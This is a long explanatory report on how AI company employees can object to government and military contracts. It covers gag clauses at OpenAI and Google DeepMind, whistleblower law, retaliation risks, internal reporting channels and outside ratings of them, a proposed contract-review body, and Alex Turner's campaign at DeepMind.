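Some former employees have since criticised OpenAI bluntly. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew of the company's practices and his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025). The old exit papers would have forbidden such a statement. OpenAI had used them in secret for about five years, and abandoned them within roughly a week of the first Vox story.

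### DeepMind's lifetime clause

At Google DeepMind in London, the restriction was in the employment contract. Many staff accepted it as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). It drew attention after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts and decided to speak publicly despite the restriction. British colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar wording.

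On 3 November The Washington Post reported that it had seen a contract in which the ban on criticism continued after employment and had no end date. It also interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared consequences from the company. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), one of them said that dozens of colleagues had discussed the clause on an internal platform and that some had posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) noted that Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds.

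Google has treated new hires, former staff and current staff differently, and some reports blur the differences.

The firmest concession applies to new hires. When Google last revised its contracts, it removed the wording that extended the ban on criticising the company beyond employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described the change more broadly, as removing the agreement from new contracts. Spider's Web and Radar Digital both wrote that Google removed only the post-employment part, so new employees who criticise the company while working there could still be in breach.

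*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against workers who criticise Google after leaving. This assurance offers some protection, since an English court may stop a company from going back on a clear promise that somebody relied on. But a former employee would have to make that argument after Google had sued, and would need to prove what the executive said. A signed release from the clause would avoid this problem.

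By 5 November, current staff were demanding a change to their contracts but had not received one. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively. Steinhorn gave no date or wording for the amendment and did not quote Google, so this was at most a plan. Even if the company deleted the post-employment ban, current staff would still be bound while they work there.

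Google says it encourages open discussion of safety and has internal channels for employees to raise problems. The assurance about enforcement did not impress one employee, who told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The clause can intimidate employees even if Google never sues. Liguori had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different".

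Liguori also told Steinhorn that no other leading AI developer had such a restrictive clause. That may be true now, but OpenAI's old exit agreement also lasted for life. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

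### Laws that limit gag clauses

Several laws make clauses like these partly unenforceable. Almost all of them do so only for reports of wrongdoing or danger.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. It applies to exit agreements and settlements as well as employment contracts, and it covers former workers. A DeepMind researcher with evidence that a targeting system was likely to endanger civilians could therefore take it to an appropriate regulator despite the lifetime clause. Section 43J would not help the same researcher publish an article arguing that Google should not work for the Pentagon, because the article would express an opinion about a lawful decision and the rest of the contract would still apply.

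In the United States, SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the defence contractor KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign statements that threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped someone from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies, including AI developers that have not listed their shares. It protects only communication with the SEC, so it does not cover an employee who talks to a journalist.

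Federal law gives employees immunity from trade secret liability for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking, and employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal trade secrets law from an employee who never received it. But the text of the immunity does not mention claims for breach of contract.

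California goes further than most states:

- An employer may not adopt or enforce a rule that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government.
- SB 53 likewise forbids large AI developers to use contracts that stop their risk staff from making the reports it protects.
- A non-disparagement clause in an employment or standard exit agreement may not stop people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace.
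- An employer offering an exit agreement must tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer, and must allow at least five business days. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines might have met that minimum, although federal law requires at least 21 days before an employee aged 40 or over can validly waive age discrimination claims.
- An employer may not control its employees' political activities. Courts have interpreted this to include advocating a cause, so an employee who campaigns for legal limits on military AI has at least an argument that their employer cannot punish them for it.

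The last rule comes closest to protecting an objection to a lawful contract, because it covers political speech even when the employee isn't reporting a suspected violation or danger. It would only weakly protect an employee who attacked the employer by name, because the employer could respond that it was enforcing loyalty or confidentiality and that the employee's politics were irrelevant.

### Dismissal, visas and careers

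Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it. British employees have more protection, but they have needed two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. This requirement is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

The best-known individual cases concern research, safety or workplace conduct, not contracts, and the employer generally disputed that criticism was the reason.

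Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The following month Google locked her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, out of its network. Google said an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with external accounts (Fortune, 2021). Mitchell had publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February, citing violations of its conduct and security policies.

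OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking a document. Aschenbrenner said it was a brainstorming note about safety with nothing sensitive in it. He also said that the company had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led to his dismissal.

In both disputes, the company could point to how the employee had handled information. Outsiders, and perhaps courts, cannot easily tell whether that was the real reason. Critics therefore have a strong practical reason to follow information rules exactly, even minor ones that colleagues ignore. In 2024, Google also dismissed dozens of people after sit-ins over its contract with Israel, but those employees had occupied offices.

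Employers can also retaliate without dismissing someone. Claire Stapleton helped organise the 2018 walkout in which 20,000 Google employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment. She said Google later told her she would be demoted, then reversed the decision "at least on paper" after she hired a lawyer. Losing interesting projects or a manager's support is hard to prove and may leave no written record.

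Dismissal is riskier for people on work visas. In the United States, holders of H-1B and several other work visas generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Someone who transferred from a foreign office on an L-1 visa cannot simply move it to another company. In Britain, the Home Office usually cuts a sponsored worker's remaining permission to stay to 60 days once the employer reports that the job has ended. An employee whose partner and children depend on the same visa may reasonably let a colleague sign first.

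The effect on careers is harder to judge. Few companies build the largest models, many of them sell to the Pentagon on similar terms, and a hiring manager may avoid someone known for public criticism. But experienced researchers are scarce. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company worried about people leaving and had not made layoffs in years. Markov was working at Anthropic, a direct competitor, when he accused Altman of lying. Mitchell later joined the AI company Hugging Face, and Gebru and Kokotajlo founded research organisations. These people are well known, though, and their experience is little guide to whether a recruiter or junior engineer who objects would struggle to find work.

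### How many employees fear retaliation

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of AI company staff on this question, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed a public letter asking for a right to warn about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did the two DeepMind employees who spoke to the Post. These cases show that some employees are afraid, but not how common that fear is, because the people who seek anonymity have the most reason to be afraid and those too frightened to talk are not counted.

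Surveys of workers in general give a rough idea of how common retaliation is. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 79 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. A change that large in three years suggests that the answers depend on circumstances or on how people understand the question. Respondents also defined retaliation for themselves, and they had reported misconduct rather than a disagreement over a customer. The figures cannot be applied directly to an AI researcher who emails an executive about a Pentagon contract, but they are a reason not to dismiss the researcher's fear of retaliation.

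### What one engineer could lose

A hypothetical engineer at a private AI developer in California earns $560,000 a year, half in cash and half in equity. This is close to the self-reported median at Anthropic. The engineer also holds $1.5 million of vested shares that they have not yet been able to sell, and would have stayed for two more years without the dispute. The calculation ignores tax, severance pay and legal costs, and assumes that the share price does not change.

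| What happens | Pay over two years | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer keeps the job | $1,120,000 | None |
| New job after six months at the same pay | $840,000 | $280,000 |
| New job after six months at $400,000 a year | $600,000 | $520,000 |
| New job after a year at $400,000 a year | $400,000 | $720,000 |
| The same, and the company cancels the vested shares | $400,000 | $2,220,000 |

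An equity condition like OpenAI's old one would therefore triple the loss in the worst case. If the share price doubled immediately after the engineer left, the loss in the third row would rise from $520,000 to $1,080,000, because the unvested shares would have been worth twice as much.

The probability of dismissal matters as much as its cost. Suppose the engineer thinks a polite private objection carries a 2 percent risk of dismissal and a leak to a newspaper carries a 50 percent risk. Based on the third row, the expected loss is about $10,000 for the objection and $260,000 for the leak. Those probabilities are guesses, and employees can substitute their own, but the gap would remain large under most plausible figures, which is a good reason to try private routes first.

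The calculation is different for other people. An engineer on an H-1B visa may not have six months to search for a job, and could lose the right to live in the United States before finding one. A former DeepMind employee might have no pay to lose but could face a lawsuit, and in England the losing side usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. Someone who has already sold several million dollars of shares can take financial risks that a recent graduate cannot.

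### Precautions before speaking up

An employee should get independent legal advice before signing exit papers, and preferably before putting a serious allegation in writing. The company's lawyers represent the company, not the employee. An employment lawyer can identify whether a moral objection also involves a suspected violation, and whom the employee must tell to be protected. An employee with clearance should not reveal classified details even to their own lawyer unless the government has authorised that lawyer to receive them.

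Employees should take particular care with exit papers. They should ask for more time if the deadline is short, find out what happens to their vested shares if they refuse to sign, and check whether the agreement restricts their participation in later tender offers. If a manager promises that the company does not enforce a clause, the employee should ask for a signed amendment deleting it. A refusal may mean that the company wants to keep the option of enforcing the clause.

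Employees should also keep records, but only ones they are entitled to have. These normally include their own employment contract, share agreements, payslips and performance reviews. Dated notes of conversations are useful if they record who said what and leave out confidential details. Forwarding company files to a personal account can give the employer a legitimate reason for dismissal, and Mitchell's case shows how quickly a company can detect large transfers. Writing down a document's title and date is usually safer, and lets a lawyer or investigator request it later. Employees should make and keep these records on their own devices and outside company accounts, which the employer can usually monitor.

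Several organisations help employees who are still deciding whether to raise a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service that lets AI company staff anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information. In Britain, the charity Protect gives workers free legal advice on whistleblowing. Whistleblower Aid, an American non-profit, provides lawyers, while The Signals Network can also help with psychological support and safe housing. These organisations cannot make a lawful contract illegal, but they can tell an employee what risks they face before anyone at the company knows about the concern.

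## Reporting channels inside the company

An employee can usually raise a concern officially with a manager, the legal or human resources department, or a compliance office, which checks that the company follows the law and its own rules. Large companies normally have a hotline that lets staff report anonymously and exchange messages with an investigator. Some have bodies that review sensitive projects or contracts, and serious reports may reach a board committee. Companies set up most of these routes to catch misconduct. They are useful for a concern about a lawful contract only if the person who receives the report has the authority to question a sale.

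### What each company offers

OpenAI has the most comprehensive published policy on raising concerns of any leading AI developer, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The version dated 12 January 2026 separates misconduct, mainly breaches of law or company policy, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith concern that the company's models or services could harm customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer who thinks a Pentagon contract would let the government profile Americans could therefore report that concern without alleging that anyone has broken a rule.

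OpenAI handles misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently. In a misconduct case, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether a breach occurred. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can escalate the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the concern is about a "business or policy decision" that appropriate people have made or are making. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

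A complaint about a contract that the chief executive negotiated could easily be dismissed, since the company's most senior decision maker was already involved. A report is more likely to succeed if the employee knows something the executives did not, such as a test result showing that a promised safeguard fails on the customer's systems. The employee should put that information at the top of the report and leave general objections for later.

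Staff can raise either kind of concern through OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify the person reporting. But its list of misconduct includes media leaks, using unauthorised communication channels, and taking documents outside company systems unless the law protects doing so. An employee who copies a contract to support a complaint could therefore be reported for misconduct.

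Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three routes for safety concerns. Staff can use an emergency system to report potentially harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum to suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel to report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic has published its policy for the anonymous channel, but AIWI notes that this policy covers only RSP breaches and that Anthropic had not published its policies for other misconduct. An employee who learned that a customer was misusing Claude could use the emergency system, but one who disliked the terms of a new sale would have only the forum, unless the sale also broke the RSP.

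In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Google has an ethics review for some projects, and Turner wrote that it apparently led the company to stop bidding for a drone contract. That suggests the review can stop a sale when the product's purpose is obvious. Turner describes the test as whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Reviewers would struggle to apply it to an "any lawful use" contract, because they cannot know which lawful uses the customer will choose.

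On 5 November 2025, after controversy over its work in the Middle East, Microsoft opened a channel for employees to raise concerns about how its technology is used. Its president, Brad Smith, announced the "Trusted Technology Review" in a memo that the company disclosed in a securities filing, according to Newsio's *Microsoft letting employees raise concerns about products after Middle East controversy* (2025). More than 200,000 workers can request a review through the internal portal where they already report workplace misconduct, security problems and legal concerns. They can do so anonymously or confidentially, and Microsoft's non-retaliation policy applies, People Matters reported.

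Microsoft's portal is the closest any of these companies has come to a general channel for contract concerns. But GeekWire described it as a way to report potential policy violations, so Microsoft could reject an objection to a sale that complies with its policies. Smith also promised to strengthen the company's existing review of certain engagements before it signs contracts. This might matter more than the portal, since a reviewer can still change the terms then.

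Microsoft had already investigated a customer that year. Israel's defence ministry had reportedly used Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza, and employees, shareholders and the public had raised concerns. In response, the company ran an internal review directed by lawyers and hired an outside law firm to establish more facts, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. Employees were only one source of pressure, so the episode does not show that an internal complaint alone would have started an investigation.

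xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, that it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees", as the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) record. This is a weak reason for secrecy. Someone deciding whether to join xAI would want to know how it treats staff who object, and outsiders cannot assess a policy they cannot read.

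| Company | Public policy | Contract concerns | Who reviews them | Anonymity and reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, if the contract could cause harm | Compliance staff with experts, sometimes a board committee | Anonymous; a reply when the review ends |
| Anthropic | Only for RSP breaches | On the anonymous channel, only if the sale breaches the RSP | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for RSP reports | Anonymous; reply terms unclear |
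| Google | No | Ethics review of some projects | Unclear | Anonymous; weak commitment to reply |
| Microsoft | Announced in a public memo | Yes, at least where a use may breach policy | Unclear | Anonymous; reply terms unclear |
| Meta | Disputed | Unclear | Unclear | Anonymous; no deadline for a reply |
| xAI | No | Unclear | Unclear | Partly anonymous; no deadline for a reply |

The entries on anonymity and replies for Google, Meta and xAI come from ratings that the Future of Life Institute published in late 2025. Meta's entry on publication is "disputed" because the institute gave the company 8 out of 10 for making its policy accessible, but two months later AIWI listed the policy as unpublished. The two organisations may have been judging different documents.

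### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in them. It must also keep a notice of employees' rights on display or send employees one every year.

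Ordinary complaint policies rarely promise as much as SB 53 requires. A manager can stop a normal complaint from going further, but directors must see one made under SB 53. AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy has the required anonymous channel but no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, an annual notice or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice. Employees who make a report under SB 53 should say so, and ask for the monthly update if it does not arrive.

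SB 53 does not cover most contract concerns, but a company may still use the same reporting procedure for them. AIWI observed that OpenAI does not restrict which employees may use its anonymous channel for SB 53 reports, and called this commendable if OpenAI intends to include everyone.

### How outside organisations rate the channels

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five areas. The overall score is the average of the five area scores. Rounded area scores for five of the companies appear here.

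| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **4.7** | **4.8** | **4.9** | **2.2** | **1.0** |

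The companies do much better at accepting reports than at dealing with them. None scored points for letting an employee appeal the outcome or for promising to acknowledge a report within a week, although OpenAI has since introduced its two-day target. The differences between the top three are too small to mean much, and Anthropic's score depends partly on what the company told the institute about a policy that outsiders could not read. None of the 29 criteria covers whether staff can challenge a lawful sale, so a company could get full marks and still reject every such complaint.

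For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company survey answers collected up to 3 June. Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, so the governance grade is only a rough measure of a company's reporting channels.

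| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | F |

The institute's comments on Meta are more useful than the grade it gave. It considered Meta's policy to be of reasonable quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee judging a channel should therefore read the policy and find out what happened to the last few people who used it.

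*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The study assesses speaking up as part of risk governance, where the median was 20 percent. A company that matched the best performer on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

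The same study found little independent oversight that could receive a complaint. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has written down, but an employee cannot hold managers to an unwritten practice.

### Whether internal hotlines work

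The best evidence on hotlines comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from a hotline provider that served about a thousand listed US companies. They found that companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in them. A busy hotline may therefore be a sign that employees trust it rather than a sign of unusual wrongdoing.

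This is a correlation, and good management might explain both the higher number of reports and the fewer legal problems. The study also measured success by lawsuits and fines. A lawful contract may lead to neither, so the finding supports using a hotline to report invented test results much more than using it to oppose a sale.

Other figures look worse for internal channels but are easy to misread. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation. This does not show how often internal reporting fails, because problems that companies fix early rarely lead to an award. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If most people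 report internally, they would make up most of these cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than external reporting.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports. The advice makes sense for someone with evidence of fraud, who can take that evidence to an agency with the power to act. It is less helpful to someone who objects to a lawful contract, because the company's executives may be the only people who can change the contract.

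Nobody outside the AI companies can measure how well the companies' internal hotlines work. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies zero for tracking outcomes such as response times, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who report. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting policy. It campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so it has an interest in the finding, but a company could easily refute it by releasing yearly figures on reports and outcomes.

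### Turner's design for reviewing contracts

Turner sent Google's leaders oversight proposals that included a body specifically for contract concerns. Google did not adopt the proposals, and Turner later published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), a version that any AI company could use.

The framework starts with two standards, which give reviewers a basis for objecting to a lawful contract:

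- **Human control over force.** The company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. A person who approves recommendations too quickly to evaluate them does not count. The standard exempts automated defences against incoming weapons.
- **No untargeted profiling.** The company's AI may not use bulk data to produce profiles or risk scores of people whom investigators have not already identified for reasons specific to them. This applies even if the government bought the data legally.

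A seven-member review body would then assess contracts against these standards. At least four members would come from AI research or development, and two from the teams that sell to or work with government customers. The seventh would be an outside specialist, such as a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict. The two members from the government teams would bring experience of defence contracts, but they could not outvote the others and would have to step aside when the body reviewed their own team's deal.

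For a contract that might involve targeting or profiling, the process would run as follows:

1. The body receives the full documents before the company signs and has ten business days to review them. It can extend this once, by up to ten more. If it raises no objection in time, the company may sign.
2. If the body finds that the contract breaches a standard, it tells the company's chief scientist within two business days.
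3. The company cannot sign until the chief scientist or chief executive either starts to fix the problem or explains in writing why the company will go ahead.
4. If a majority of the body still disagrees after reading the explanation, the company counts the decision as an override in a yearly report to all its AI staff.
5. If six of the seven members still disagree, or five in a case about the use of force, the finding goes to a committee of the board, which may choose to do nothing.

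Turner said the delay was capped at ten days, but with the extension it could reach 20 business days, or about four weeks. Google's talks with the Pentagon lasted long enough for such a review, but Anthropic's three-day ultimatum was too short. A company under that kind of pressure would have to rely on standards it had already adopted. Contracts for translation, logistics and other uses outside the two standards could go ahead immediately, and the body would check them within 15 business days of signing.

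The body could not veto a contract. Turner expected sales staff and executives to resist the plan, so he kept the body's powers small to make the plan easier to accept. He included the route to the board partly as something to give up in negotiations. The main sanction would be telling staff how often leaders had overridden the body and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive had made the decision, but staff would not see the findings themselves. To abolish the body, leaders would have to give AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

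Employees would also have their own reporting channel, separate from the general compliance office and from managers responsible for defence revenue. Anyone on the AI staff could report a possible breach, by name or anonymously, to the body's full-time staff, who would have ten business days to assess it. A good-faith concern would be enough to make a report. An employee assigned to a government project could also ask for its status and get an answer within ten business days. If leaders had overridden a finding against the project, the company could not require the employee to keep working on it. This right may matter more to an individual employee than the yearly report, which could appear many months after the company signed the contract.

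For classified contracts, two or three members of the body would hold security clearances and give the others an unclassified summary of their conclusions. The company could not use secrecy to hide a contract's existence, customer or stated purpose from the body, and would refuse any deal whose classification rules prevented it from monitoring the relevant uses. The Pentagon would probably resist that condition, since Google cannot see what happens on the Pentagon's classified networks.

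The design has two weaknesses. First, it depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the members and can remove them by giving a written reason. If the chief scientist leaves, the body's chair takes over these powers, which protects the body only if the chief scientist chose the chair well. Second, a company lawyer attends every discussion so that the company can claim legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court. This should reassure executives who fear that a record of ignored warnings would help someone sue them. But AIWI criticised OpenAI's policy for leaving room for such claims, which could keep useful evidence from an employee who sues over retaliation. Turner's framework would probably be safer for staff if it excluded retaliation complaints from the privilege.

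Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has objected more basically to governance boards, saying that one "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He had earlier tried to put DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Google refused, and he came to favour trust between leaders and having a personal say in decisions. If he is right, members of Turner's body would approve a bad contract when the chief executive strongly wanted it, and the company could then cite their approval in its defence.

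Turner accepts that a board might yield, but replies that an executive faces the same pressure with worse incentives, having company shares, friends among the other leaders and an identity built around the company. When an executive gives way in private, staff may never learn that there was an argument. The comparison is convincing, and Google's contract supports it, because Hassabis had a say and the company still accepted terms with no binding limits. But this does not show that the body would have obtained better terms. A chief executive who expected no reaction from staff could override every finding and publish the number of overrides each year, so the framework would restrain leaders only if employees were willing to act on that number.

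## Persuading managers and executives

An employee can also skip the official channels and talk directly to the people who make the decisions. The best-documented attempt is by Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind. Between January and April 2026, he tried to persuade Google's leaders to stop serving US immigration agencies, and then to refuse an "any lawful use" deal with the Pentagon. His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* gives the dates of most of the messages and meetings.

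### Looking for one person with influence

Turner began in late January, after Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officers had shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department, partly through other companies, and Turner wanted the sales to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. He assumed its executives had also prepared for sit-ins, strikes and even mass resignations, and he guessed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would respond more readily to a business problem than to a moral appeal.

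Turner therefore looked for someone Pichai could not risk losing, and chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean had publicly condemned Pretti's killing. On 9 February Turner asked him whether he shared the goal and how to help. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud.

In his email, Turner raised only human rights and Google's reputation, and stressed that he had no objection to working with lawful governments of either party. None of the three executives replied. He had asked for a lot, an immediate end to work with DHS, and had written to all three at once, so each could leave the answer to the others. He went back to Dean and asked him to lunch, which Dean agreed to have a few weeks later.

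### Building support among colleagues

On 25 February, Turner read about the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic while he was at a conference in Paris. He now aimed to stop Google from accepting similar terms. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI hosted the conference. Its steering committee chair, Stuart Russell, is a well-known campaigner against autonomous weapons. Turner asked Russell and others to support Anthropic publicly, hoping they would influence the many DeepMind staff who respect them. The association never made a statement.

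The next day he posted in DeepMind's staff channel for current events, calling on the industry to stand with Anthropic. The post drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he kept posting for several reasons:

- Leaders would find it more costly to stay silent.
- Senior people read the channel, so he could put arguments to them that would have seemed presumptuous in a direct message.
- Colleagues would see that others shared their discomfort.
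- If staff understood the weaknesses in OpenAI's contract, Google could not reassure them with similar wording.
- Later posts gave people a deniable way to hint that they might leave.

He also learned from the reactions whom to approach privately. He understood that Google disliked people organising openly in large channels. A former employee told Nolan that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-imagery contract.

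Turner then wrote a petition to Dean, and a few friends helped him collect about 250 signatures within a day or two. He chose Dean over Pichai because he thought Dean already cared about the issue but did not feel responsible for the decision. The petition asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed the red lines, and showed him that colleagues would support him if he tried.

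Turner told signatories not to share the petition outside the company and did not speak to reporters himself. The New York Times obtained it anyway, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* summarised its demands, which were the same two red lines as Anthropic's. Anyone who circulates a petition to hundreds of colleagues should assume that a journalist will read it. Turner later regretted asking for protection from surveillance only for Americans. The organisers and many signatories wanted it for everyone, but the organisers had dropped that demand before any bargaining began, to improve their chances.

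### Memos, reassurances and a lunch

In March, Turner sent Google's legal department several memos urging the company to file a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Dean and other employees had done in their own names. He appealed to Google's interests, arguing that if the threat against Anthropic succeeded, the government could use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Google did not file a brief, though Microsoft did.

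Senior managers kept telling him not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He answered with a memo explaining why they probably would sign one. Google had already complied with the government when less was at stake, sold a lot to the government, and faced antitrust cases. DeepMind's AI principles had also become vague. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded nobody. The managers said they shared his aim and disagreed only with his forecast, so they had no reason to act until it came true, by which time Google had signed.

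Turner prepared for the lunch with Dean. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner reasoned that the pledge would oblige Dean to leave if Google signed the contract. Several senior employees had also signalled that they would take a stand with Pichai if Dean did. Since Pichai might ask Dean what it would take to keep him, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. He feared that a vaguer demand, such as "don't sign a bad deal", would produce a contract that only looked better.

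Turner and Dean met on 17 March. Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed.

### Hassabis and the policy staff

Turner spent about a week trying to get the proposal to Hassabis through management. When that failed, he messaged Hassabis directly on 1 April. He did not expect Hassabis to resign over the deal, but thought he might win some of the transparency measures. In the brief message, Turner stressed that the oversight would be advisory and that a legal expert on military AI had called the proposal "actually pretty good".

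Hassabis replied that two senior policy staff should evaluate it. This was the closest the campaign came to an official hearing, but the process stalled within days. Neither answered Turner's first message. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, and he waited about a week to speak to them. They liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months.

Turner told the senior staff that this was too slow. In a memo of 9 January, the Pentagon had given its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" terms. He asked the senior staff at least to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply. Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the junior staff's initial review was the only one he knew of.

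On 27 April, 26 days after Turner messaged Hassabis, the press reported that Google had signed. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on Signal.

### Why a few people might matter more than a crowd

Turner believed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. AI teams depend heavily on a few people who are hard to replace, so he thought Google might care if ten of them resigned. He then thought Dean alone might be enough. In Hirschman's terms, he was trying to strengthen his own voice with someone else's threat of exit.

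There is some evidence that Dean had this leverage. He says that when he left in August to found a startup, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking workforces had made mass pressure harder to organise than in 2018. But losing a prominent employee does not by itself change a contract. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in a single week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees attributed such departures to rival offers, the chance of getting rich from company shares and frustration at falling behind. People who leave for those reasons give the company no cause to reconsider a military contract. To influence a contract, a valued employee has to tell the company what would make them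 stay while it can still agree to it.

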